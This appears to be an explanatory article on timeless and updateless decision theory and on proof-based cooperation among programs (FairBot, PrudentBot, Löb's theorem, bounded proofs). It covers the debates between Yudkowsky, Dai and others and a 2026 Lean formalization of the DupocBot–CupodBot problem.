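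The agent's choice of node matters. The September 2009 post *Decision theory* also describes agents that operate on a node for their own physical "innards". Such an agent takes one box, because the predictor scans those innards before filling the boxes. But two calculators can agree without either having scanned the other, and only a node for the abstract computation covers that case.

Real predictors and copies are imperfect. A predictor may not run the agent's computation at all, just as the young Gauss is said to have summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the prediction is certain to match, Yudkowsky uses a single node for both computations. If it only probably matches, he draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and gives it an error rate. Under this method, as under EDT, an agent facing a copy that matches its move with probability *q*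 should cooperate when *q* is above 5/7. Yudkowsky calls the arrow "somewhat ad-hoc" and concedes that causal graphs aren't well suited to uncertainty about mathematics.

Yudkowsky's main argument for TDT is that other agents would want to adopt something like it. He calls a theory reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it and can rewrite itself would not want to switch to another. CDT fails this test. A CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor will rewrite itself at 7 a.m. to take one box, but only if the predictor examines it after 7 a.m. If the predictor read its code a minute earlier, the agent will still take both boxes, because rewriting itself can't affect an examination that is already over. Yudkowsky considered this cutoff absurd. He claimed reflective consistency for TDT only on problems where the payoff depends on the agent's decisions and not on the algorithm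 behind them. The 2010 paper describes the core of the procedure but leaves the complete algorithm for later.

### Dai's design

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) takes the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, *S*, and receives a string of data, *X*, containing all its memories and sensory input. It must return another string, *Y*, as its decision. Dai asks what would follow if *S* returned one output rather than another.

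The most direct consequences are in other programs. Any program that calls *S* as a subroutine with input *X* will receive *Y* and continue accordingly. The choice also has consequences for programs that never call *S* but contain a different subroutine that always gives the same answers. Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind, with the agent somewhere inside it. He recalled in the comments that he had posted a similar idea to a mailing list in 2001 without pursuing it very far. The new post develops it into a design:

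1. The designer gives *S* a list of world programs, *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on. These are the programs that the universe might be, or whose behavior the designer cares about for some other reason.
2. The designer also gives *S* a utility function *U*, which scores every combination of ways the programs could run. Dai calls one complete run of *P*₁ an execution history, *E*₁, and likewise for the others.
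3. *S* receives an input *X*.
4. For each possible output *Y*, *S* estimates how the world programs would run if it returned *Y* on input *X*. The result is a probability, P_Y, for each combination of histories.
5. *S* returns the *Y* with the highest value of Σ P_Y(*E*₁, *E*₂, …) × *U*(*E*₁, *E*₂, …), where the sum runs over all combinations of histories.

The fourth step is difficult because *S* usually can't run whole universes to see what happens. Dai instead gives *S* a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that produces the probabilities. He says this is a placeholder for an unsolved problem.

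The agent never uses its input *X* to revise its probabilities for the world programs. *X* only determines which calls to *S* the present choice controls. The theory therefore became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai included an example to show that an agent like this can still learn from experience. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the AI must state the probability of red before each draw. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that came up, so over many draws it does best by stating the true frequency. The AI gives every possible order of the balls the same weight and never changes those weights. But its answer after seeing one red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with red, and the second ball is red in four-ninths of those. It therefore answers 4/9, as an ordinary Bayesian would after updating.

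### Counterfactual mugging

Updating and not updating lead to different choices in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle devised by the forum member Vladimir Nesov. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

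Dai modeled this with a short world program, which looks like this in slightly simplified form:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and Omega_predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The output of *S* on the input "heads" matters in two places. It decides whether the agent loses $100 after heads, and, through the prediction, whether it gains $10,000 after tails. If the prediction is always right, the final balances are:

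| Output of *S* on "heads" | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| **Refuse** | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A UDT agent pays, even if Omega isn't a very accurate predictor. If Omega is right with probability *a*, paying is worth 50 + 5,000*a* on average and refusing is worth 5,100 − 5,000*a*, so paying is better whenever *a* is above 50.5%.

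An agent that updates has already ruled out tails, so it sees only the loss of $100 and refuses to pay. TDT refuses for this reason, as do CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky admitted under Dai's post that he didn't know how to handle the case and that it lay outside the class of problems TDT was built for. After some thought, he suspected that his argument for TDT might force him to accept Dai's theory, because an agent that expected to face such muggings would want to be one that pays.

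LessWrong's wiki overview, *Updateless Decision Theory*, shows how much the other theories' answers depend on timing. It assumes that Omega predicts by copying the agent and simulating the copy. A CDT agent agrees to pay if it can commit before Omega makes the copy, because the commitment causes the copy to pay too. It refuses if the offer comes between the copying and the toss. An EDT agent agrees at any time before the toss and refuses once it has seen heads. A UDT agent needs no opportunity to commit, because it always does what it would have wanted to commit to.

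The objection to paying is that the agent knows the coin landed heads, so it is giving up real money for a prize it would have received only in a situation that didn't occur. Drescher, who joined the discussion under Dai's post, had argued for a similar sacrifice in his book. He remarked that the sacrifice is easier to defend if the coin is a quantum one and every outcome happens in some branch of the universe, since someone then does get the $10,000. But Yudkowsky pointed out that the puzzle also works with an unknown binary digit of pi in place of the coin, and then the $10,000 would be paid only in a mathematically impossible world. To justify paying in that case, one has to explain why the agent's original uncertainty should still count after it learns the result. The strongest answer on the forum was that agents who think this way do better on average, as judged before the toss.

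Yudkowsky called another consequence of UDT "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". Suppose a fair coin is flipped. After tails, you wake in a red room, while after heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a vast number of copies wake in green ones. If you wake in a red room and reason as a random member of the group of copies, you will be nearly certain of tails, because after heads almost all the copies see green. In Yudkowsky's reading, a UDT agent who wakes in a red room still acts as if the chance of tails were 50%.

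Judging choices from the original beliefs also changes how an agent treats its own threats. In the wiki's example, Alice warns Bob that she will track him down and beat him up if he steals from her. If Alice follows CDT, she lets a small theft go, because carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off. Under UDT, she may carry it out if thieves rarely rob people who carry out such threats. A Responder in the Ultimatum Game can use the same reasoning to refuse a $1 offer.

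### Two numbered copies

In February 2010, Dai published a counterexample to his own design. Someone copies an agent and tells one copy "1" and the other copy "2". Each must answer "A" or "B" without communicating. If their answers differ, each gets $10; otherwise, neither gets anything. Both copies want to maximize the total.

The original design, now called UDT1, chooses a single output for the input it has received. The copy that sees "1" needs to know what the other copy will say if the first answers "A". If it expects the other to reason as it does and give the same answer, "A" and "B" both look worthless. Both copies might then break the tie by picking "A", which comes first in the alphabet, and get nothing. Knowing how closely their reasoning matches doesn't help, because they need to give different answers.

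Dai's solution was to have the agent choose a whole policy instead of a single output. In this example there are four:

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Each copy draws up this list before taking its own number into account. Two policies tie for best, but both copies break the tie in the same way, for example by taking the first one in the list. After choosing a policy, each copy looks up its number. The first answers "A", the second answers "B", and they get the full $20. Hofstadter's players had to roll dice to act differently while following the same policy, but these copies can use their numbers.

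This version is called UDT1.1. McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* compares the two versions. In UDT1, the mathematical intuition takes an input, an output and a combination of histories, and returns a probability. In UDT1.1, it takes a policy *f* and a combination of histories *E*, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*), where *M* is the probability that the intuition returns. This calculation doesn't use the input, so an agent that remembers the best policy never has to calculate another expected utility.

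UDT1 could succeed in this example if its designer gave it an intuition that answering "A" to "1" leads the copies to give different answers, and that answering "B" to "2" does too. Each copy would then give the right answer. But the designer would have to work out the solution first and build it into the intuition, whereas UDT1.1 finds it by comparing the policies.

Choosing among policies takes more computation. An agent with two possible outputs and ten possible inputs has 1,024 policies to compare, and one with twenty inputs has more than a million. For simplicity, Dai had described his first design as a brute-force search, and a practical version of either design would need shortcuts.

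UDT1.1 also differs from TDT in how it works out consequences. As the wiki overview explains, TDT performs surgery on a causal graph, as CDT does. UDT is closer to EDT, because it conditions on the agent having a certain output or policy and estimates what else would then be true.

### Cooperation with hidden source code

CliqueBot and programs like it cooperate because they can read each other's source code. In a comment under his August 2009 post, Dai asked whether AIs would cooperate if they couldn't. In his scenario, Omega asks two people, both at least as skilled as Yudkowsky and Nesov, to design one AI each. The AIs will face some problems alone, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, and then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against each other with their source code hidden. Each designer's utility equals their own AI's total score.

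Dai thought the AIs would defect. He assumed that their designers decide independently, so each does better by building a defector, whatever the other does. If TDT or UDT would make the AIs cooperate, each designer will add an exception to prevent it. Dai took this as a sign that neither theory was the final answer, since a good theory shouldn't need exceptions. He proposed instead that an AI should do what its creator would have wanted if the creator could have written down the best response to every possible input. If the creator followed CDT, the AI would take one box in Newcomb's problem but defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

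Yudkowsky answered that a TDT agent doesn't need an exception because, even with other TDT agents, it cooperates only when choosing to do so makes the other player's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. He argued that in any situation where a designer would be right to program defection, a TDT agent would work this out and defect by itself.

Yudkowsky also denied that the designers' choices were independent. The designers don't communicate, but they are all trying to work out the smart thing to do in the same situation. Dai was confident that any sensible designer would choose defection, and Yudkowsky replied that this was already a prediction about how strangers reason. If an argument is so compelling that everyone can be expected to follow it, then the choices of the people who follow it are correlated, and they should take this into account when deciding what to conclude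 from it.

Nesov thought the problem had no definite answer because it didn't specify enough about what the players know of each other. He also doubted that two such agents would settle on mutual cooperation. One player could cooperate for certain while the other cooperates only with some probability, and that outcome would also be on the Pareto frontier. Choosing among these outcomes is a bargaining problem, which he didn't know how to solve. Even agents that trust each other's reasoning completely face this problem, unless their situations are so alike that they must make the same move.

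Dai's best objection was that even if nearly all skilled designers build TDT agents, one might not. He imagined a designer who pretends to agree with Yudkowsky, secretly builds a defector, and has it alter his memory so that no evidence remains. This defector would exploit all the other AIs. Yudkowsky accepted that a rare and unpredictable defector could profit, but replied that if designers had a predictable motive to build defectors, TDT agents would expect to meet them and would defect as well.

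Dai turned the objection into a game in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Omega supplies two TDT agents, and you submit a third agent of your choice. All three know which programs are taking part, but none knows which of the other two it is playing. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0.

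- If you submit a CDT agent, it defects. Each TDT agent has a 50% chance of facing it and a 50% chance of facing the other TDT agent, which will make the same choice as itself. Cooperating is worth 2.5 on average and defecting is worth 1, so the TDT agents cooperate. Your agent gets 6.
- If you submit a TDT agent, all three cooperate and yours gets 5.

Even a person who follows TDT would therefore submit a CDT agent. Dai concluded that TDT is not reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed reflective consistency only for a class of problems that excludes this game, because the other agents respond to the type of agent you submit and not only to its move. He also suggested that if you submit a CDT agent, the TDT agents might refuse to cooperate at all, to discourage you from submitting one. But you could submit one anyway and expect them to give in, and he had no theory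 of who "acts first" in such a standoff.

Dai's example shows that TDT agents can do worse than a defector among them, and that a person choosing an agent may prefer the defector. But the TDT agents would do worse if they defected too, because their average would fall from 2.5 to 1. In 2023, Dai wrote that he still considered the problem open. Without access to source code, an agent needs some other reason to believe that its choice is connected to a stranger's, and nobody in the exchange could say how to measure that connection.

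### When the agent can simulate the predictor

More computing power would seem to be an advantage for an agent of this kind. In a comment on his own post, cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, listed a problem in which it does harm. (The name belongs to the programmer Vladimir Slepnev.) It is called "agent simulates predictor". The agent faces Newcomb's problem, but it has far more computing power than the predictor and can work out exactly what the predictor did. The predictor can't simulate the agent in return, but it can reason about the agent in general terms:

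1. The agent is powerful enough to simulate me and find out what I predicted.
2. Once it knows my prediction, it will treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed.
3. It will then prefer both boxes, whatever I predicted.
4. So I should predict that it takes both boxes and leave the opaque box empty.

The agent runs its simulation, finds that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

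UDT1.1 was supposed to prevent mistakes of this kind, because it chooses its policy before taking account of its observations. But the agent can calculate the predictor's answer without observing anything, and UDT1.1 still updates on the mathematical facts it works out while choosing a policy.

Nesov argued that the problem was badly posed because it stipulates a predictor that ignores the agent's decision, as a rock would, and an agent can't be blamed for failing to influence a rock. Drescher agreed that the predictor doesn't depend on the agent in the sense that UDT uses, but questioned whether that was the right sense. Dai returned to the thread in 2023 to disagree with Nesov. He argued that the predictor differs from a rock because it leaves the box empty after reasoning correctly about how the agent thinks, and would have made a different prediction about a different agent.

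Another commenter suggested that the agent could decide not to simulate the predictor and rely on the predictor to foresee this. cousin_it replied that the right answer is easy to see in this case. The difficulty was finding a general theory that would produce it, and the existing versions of UDT had "no concept of 'stop thinking'".

The same weakness affects bargaining. In a second problem on cousin_it's list, two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. Two superintelligences could presumably agree on $5 each. But a human playing against a superintelligence can write $9, knowing that the superintelligence will predict this and do best by writing $1. The superintelligence gets the smaller share because it can predict its opponent. Dai thinks an agent should be updateless about logical facts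 as well as observations, but says that nobody knows how to do this without causing other problems. Later work on the updateless prior addresses this question.

### Logical counterfactuals

TDT and UDT both depend on logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. An agent that is going to cooperate must consider what would happen if its computation returned "defect", which is as impossible as 678 × 987 equaling 669,168. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false statement about mathematics, so logic alone doesn't determine which consequences the agent should believe.

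An exchange with Drescher in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) shows how an agent could choose badly by reasoning from what its own choice would imply. The agent chooses among numbered actions, where action 1 is worth 1, action 2 is worth 2, and so on. It knows that it always picks the most valuable action. While considering action 6, it reasons that if it chooses this action, the action must be at least as good as action 7, and so worth at least 7. Each step is valid, but action 6 is worth 6.

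Yudkowsky answered that surgery prevents the agent from inferring anything about its reasons from its choice, because setting its output to "action 6" cuts the arrows that lead from those reasons to the output. This works if someone has already drawn the right graph, but he admitted in his 2009 summary that TDT had no complete method for drawing one when computations depend on each other, are imperfectly correlated, or reason about each other without running each other. Programs that meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma are usually in one of these situations.

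Yudkowsky concedes that a TDT agent imagines impossible worlds every time it makes a choice, since all but one of the outputs it considers are impossible. He defends this by arguing that the agent doesn't yet know which ones they are. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, may imagine that it takes one box while an exact simulation of it takes both, which it can immediately see is impossible. The defense is weaker when an agent can work out its own decision, or its predictor's, before it has finished choosing.

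The difficulty in UDT is specifying the mathematical intuition. Dai's formula is exact once the intuition has supplied its probabilities, but it hardly limits what they should be. In the example of the numbered copies, UDT1 succeeds with one intuition and fails with another. A full theory would also need to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, a problem known as logical uncertainty.

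One commenter under Dai's post suggested a way around these problems. Suppose that the world program contains marked calls to an oracle that always returns the agent's future output. For each possible choice, the agent can substitute that choice for every marked call and run the program. It then makes the choice with the best result. An agent using this method takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and no simulation has to contain another. Dai objected that the real world has no such marks. An AI that met Omega would have to discover for itself which parts of the world depend on its decision, and by a theorem of computer science no single method can do this for every program. If a human marks the calls in advance, Dai wrote, the human may already have solved most of the problem.

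## Proving that the other player will cooperate, 2010 to 2026

CliqueBot only checks whether its opponent's source code matches its own. A program could instead use the code to search for a proof of what the opponent will do. This idea began as a forum puzzle in 2010 and has since led to theorems, many of which have computer-checked proofs. The programs in these theorems are much simpler than the agents that Dai and Yudkowsky had in mind, but the results about them are exact.

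### From a puzzle to FairBot

In *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, asked what a program would do if it searched for proofs about itself. His program has its own source code and a proof checker, which tests whether a text is a valid proof. It searches every possible proof up to some enormous length for one showing that it returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and if all three searches fail, it returns 0.

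Slepnev showed that the program returns 1, although the obvious guess is 0 because the first proof seems to have no starting point. The result depends on the order of the searches. By the same argument, the program would return 2 if it first searched for a proof that it returns 2.

Slepnev then had two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each searches for a proof that both make the same move, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. He showed that they cooperate, even if they use different proof systems and different limits on proof length, provided that both are strong enough. Against an unconditional defector, such a program defects. The two moves then match, but the program can't have found a proof of this, because finding one would have made it cooperate.

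FairBot has a simpler test:

```
Read the opponent's source code.
Search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program.
If there is one, cooperate.
Otherwise, defect.
```

In the version Barasz and colleagues studied, the proof must use Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs, so PA can express and prove statements about what programs do. This FairBot is an idealization, because it defects if no proof of any length exists, and no real computer could establish that by searching.

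FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because it is easy to prove that CooperateBot cooperates. Assuming that PA proves only true statements, FairBot defects against DefectBot, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. On the same assumption, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates too.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so a proof about one seems to require an earlier proof about the other, and so on without end. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection also both look consistent with this rule. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do in a version of this problem. All of them either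 guessed that the programs would defect or gave an invalid argument that they would cooperate. Slepnev found the proof that they cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues published it with his permission.

### Löb's theorem

The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of axioms can prove that a statement is true if it is provable. Then, by Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement itself.

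In symbols, let φ be any statement. "PA ⊢ φ" means that a proof of φ in PA exists. □φ is a statement within PA which says the same thing, that some number encodes a proof of φ. The theorem is:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

PA can't prove that its own proofs are reliable in general, meaning that it can't prove □φ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ only if it can also prove φ, so if it proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Some of the statements for which PA can prove □φ → φ are ones that a proof would make true. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, recall the logician Raymond Smullyan's example of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure is bound to work.

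The proof of the theorem is short. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. Gödel's method for building self-referential statements provides a statement Ψ that means "if Ψ is provable, then φ is true".
2. Suppose that Ψ is provable. Then PA proves that if Ψ is provable, φ is true.
3. PA can also check the proof of Ψ, so it proves that Ψ is provable.
4. From these two results, PA proves φ. So if Ψ is provable, φ is provable.
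5. By assumption, if φ is provable, it is true. So if Ψ is provable, φ is true.
6. This is exactly what Ψ says. PA can carry out all the reasoning so far, which amounts to a proof of Ψ.
7. So Ψ is provable, and by step 5, φ is true. PA can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves φ.

Slepnev's solution to his puzzle follows the same course in twelve steps, with a length limit on every proof.

To apply the theorem to two FairBots, call them FairBot 1 and FairBot 2, since their code may differ. Let *A* be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and *B* the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. PA can prove each of these lines:

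1. □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, as anyone can confirm from the source code.
2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*). A proof that both cooperate gives a proof about each.
4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. *A* and *B*. This is Löb's theorem, with "*A* and *B*" as φ.

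So there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program's search succeeds, and both cooperate.

The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection. It would require PA to prove that if mutual defection is provable, both programs defect. FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. A proof that the opponent defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

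Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. Each gets 3, and a player who switches to another program can't get more, because the only higher payoff, 5, goes to a player who defects while FairBot cooperates.

### Payor's proof

Critch and colleagues concede that the argument is hard to grasp intuitively, because Ψ has no obvious connection to the players. The forum post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* develops a suggestion by James Payor that avoids Ψ by changing the condition for cooperating. In this version, a player betrays its opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player cooperates exactly when there is a proof that its opponent doesn't betray it.

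Suppose that two players are fair in this sense and can read each other's code.

1. Suppose there is a proof that player 2 cooperates. Then there is also a proof that player 2 doesn't betray player 1, because betrayal involves defecting.
2. Player 1 is fair, so it cooperates.
3. This means that player 1 never defects when there is a proof that player 2 cooperates. In other words, player 1 doesn't betray player 2.
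4. The first three steps are themselves a proof that player 1 doesn't betray player 2.
5. Player 2 is fair, so it cooperates. The same reasoning with the players exchanged shows that player 1 cooperates too.

*A* now means that player 1 cooperates, and *B* means that player 2 cooperates. "Player 1 doesn't betray player 2" is then □*B* → *A*, and player 2 cooperates exactly when □(□*B* → *A*). The general result behind this is Payor's lemma: if PA ⊢ (□(□φ → φ) → φ), then PA ⊢ φ. Its proof uses no self-referential statement.

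The new test is equivalent to FairBot's, but proving this requires Löb's theorem. The short proof therefore explains why a program with Payor's test cooperates, although it doesn't make the original result any easier to prove. A commenter also found it odd to treat betrayal as the opponent's choice, since betrayal requires a proof that the victim cooperates, which depends on the victim.

### PrudentBot and other modal agents

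The cooperation proof uses only the fact that each program cooperates when it finds the right proof. FairBots therefore cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or differ by an extra space, which would make two CliqueBots defect. The programs don't even need the same axioms, as long as the axioms they share are enough for the argument. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots cooperate even though one uses PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent and the other uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent.

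FairBot's one clear weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, when it could defect and get 5. Barasz and colleagues think that people who call this decent behavior are imagining CooperateBot as a person. They describe someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could "defect" by mutating into a form that puts its host in the hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak, but it almost never does. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, and nobody would infect their friends to reward the virus for not mutating. The case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behavior, or if the host cared about the welfare of viruses, which would change the payoffs.

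They therefore designed PrudentBot, which has an additional test:

```
Cooperate if both of these are true:
    PA proves that the opponent cooperates with this program.
    PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.
Otherwise, defect.
```

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The test involving DefectBot excludes opponents that cooperate with everyone. It uses PA+1 because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that no such proof exists, but PA can't, because it would then prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against its own copies.

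With the usual payoffs, and Row's payoff first, the results are:

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

PrudentBot is unexploitable, like FairBot, and matches or beats it against all four opponents.

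All four programs are modal agents, which means that each one's move depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts, both toward the agent itself and toward a fixed list of simpler modal agents. CliqueBot isn't one, because it can treat two opponents differently even if they always behave the same way. The definition makes it possible to calculate the result of any match between modal agents in finite time, although the agents themselves search through infinitely many proofs. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that does this calculation and used it to check their results.

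Barasz and colleagues also proved that PrudentBot must test how its opponent treats a third party in order to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts toward the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent therefore can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with both.

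### Why there is no best program

No program does best against every opponent. For any program you submit, someone could write a spiteful opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. Restricting the contest to modal agents, which can't react to the details of a program's text, might seem to solve the problem.

Barasz and colleagues found that no modal agent does best against every opponent. Their TrollBot is a modal agent that cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. The behavior that helps a program in one match can therefore always lead to a worse result in another.

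Restricting the contest to modal agents also hides some weaknesses. JustBot, for example, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot, but no modal agent can.

Every modal agent has limited powers of prediction. WaitFairBot is a variant of FairBot whose cooperation can be proved only by adding a series of axioms about consistency. Its designer chooses the length of the series. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if the series is long enough. They omit the proof because it is long.

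These results don't rule out every standard for calling one program the best, and the paper lists finding a good standard as an open problem. The paper treats PrudentBot as good enough for the opponents it is likely to meet, since nobody would build a TrollBot without a special reason. That is a guess about which programs people will write, and the paper gives no formal argument for it.

### Proofs of limited length

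A program that runs on a real computer must stop searching at some point. Critch's version, FairBot*ₖ*, searches only proofs of up to *k* symbols. If *k* is tiny, it finds no proof and defects even against CooperateBot. With a larger *k*, one might still expect two copies to reach the limit before finding a proof, because a proof about another proof tends to be longer than the original.

Critch showed that they don't, by proving a version of Löb's theorem with length limits. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let □*ₙ* mean "has a proof of at most *n* symbols". The theorem says:

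If the system proves that □*ₖ* *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*, then for some threshold, it proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above that threshold.

The same general argument covers every *k*, and adapting it to a particular *k* mostly means writing that number down. Large numbers take few symbols to write relative to their size (10¹⁰⁰ has only 101 digits), so when *k* is large enough, the proof fits within a limit of *k* symbols. Critch took *p*(*k*) to be "FairBot*ₖ* cooperates with its copy" and concluded that two copies cooperate whenever *k* is above the threshold.

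He extended this to pairs of different programs, provided that each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, and that each raises its proof-search limit for opponents with long source code.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the threshold is. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests that mathematicians start by calculating the smallest sufficient *k* for two specific programs in a weak proof system. The search could also take a very long time, because a program that tries every text in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order, so two programs that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that programs with a well-guided search could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

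### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues call FairBot*ₖ* DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Later work calls the two programs DupocBot and CupodBot.

CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, so it never exploits anyone. If its proofs are limited to ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. DupocBot is never exploited, but it will exploit an opponent whose cooperation is too hard to verify.

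CupodBot therefore seems more likely to cooperate, but two CupodBots with a high limit defect against each other, while two DupocBots cooperate. Löb's theorem explains both results. A proof that the CupodBots defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists, and they find it. When Critch and colleagues presented the DupocBot match to about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science, around 95% expected the search to fail and the programs to defect.

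The result also extends to programs that cooperate only with some probability. Suppose each program cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof that the other cooperates with a probability of at least *q*. Critch and colleagues proved that, for *q* of at least 0.5 and a high enough limit, both cooperate with a probability of at least 2*q* − 1, or 0.9 if *q* is 0.95. They also suggest that institutions planning to open their inner workings to one another should first adopt policies like DupocBot's. This suggestion is much more speculative, because an organization's rules don't determine its behavior the way source code determines a program's.

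Their paper lists ten open problems, including what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same limit. They conjectured that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate. This would follow if the programs had to make opposite moves, because DupocBot is unexploitable and so can't be the one that cooperates. But symmetry doesn't prove that they must. The programs are not exact mirror images, because exchanging the letters C and D in a program's code doesn't exchange them inside its proof checker.

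In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the problem by building a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. It extends PA with two symbols for the two moves. An axiom says that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. Exchanging the symbols throughout any valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The rest of the argument is short:

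1. Suppose that DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it.
2. Exchanging the two moves turns this into a proof, of the same length, that DupocBot defects against CupodBot.
3. CupodBot has the same limit, so it finds that proof and defects.
4. But then the proof in step 1 has a false conclusion, which can't happen in a system that proves only true statements.
5. So DupocBot finds no proof, and it defects.
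6. If CupodBot found a proof that DupocBot defects, exchanging the moves would give DupocBot the proof that it lacks. So CupodBot finds none either, and it cooperates.

When DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0 at every length limit. The results for two DupocBots and for two CupodBots hold only above some threshold. The proof covers this system, and a system that treated the two moves differently would need a separate argument.

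### What Lean has checked, and what remains open

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language with a small core program that verifies every step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, about 159,000 lines in total, in about two months under human direction. Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so this doesn't weaken the results. Readers still need to examine the ten definitions on which the results rest, because Lean can't check whether a definition captures the intended idea. Another Lean library from 2026, by A. M. Berns, covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, but without length limits.

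The new work also replaces an assumption with a theorem. Löb's argument requires a system to verify its own proofs without making them too much longer. Critch had thought it reasonable to expect the length to grow only in proportion to the original. Duclaux and colleagues proved that in their system it grows no faster than the original length to the sixteenth power, and that this weaker bound is enough. The proof takes up 96,000 of the lines.

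They then worked through all 78 possible matches among twelve programs, including each program against itself, and settled 69 of them, at least for high limits. The other nine depend on an open question about the length of proofs. For any number *n*, the system can prove that no proof of up to *n* symbols leads to a contradiction, because in principle it could check them all. Nobody knows whether it can prove this in only about *n* symbols.

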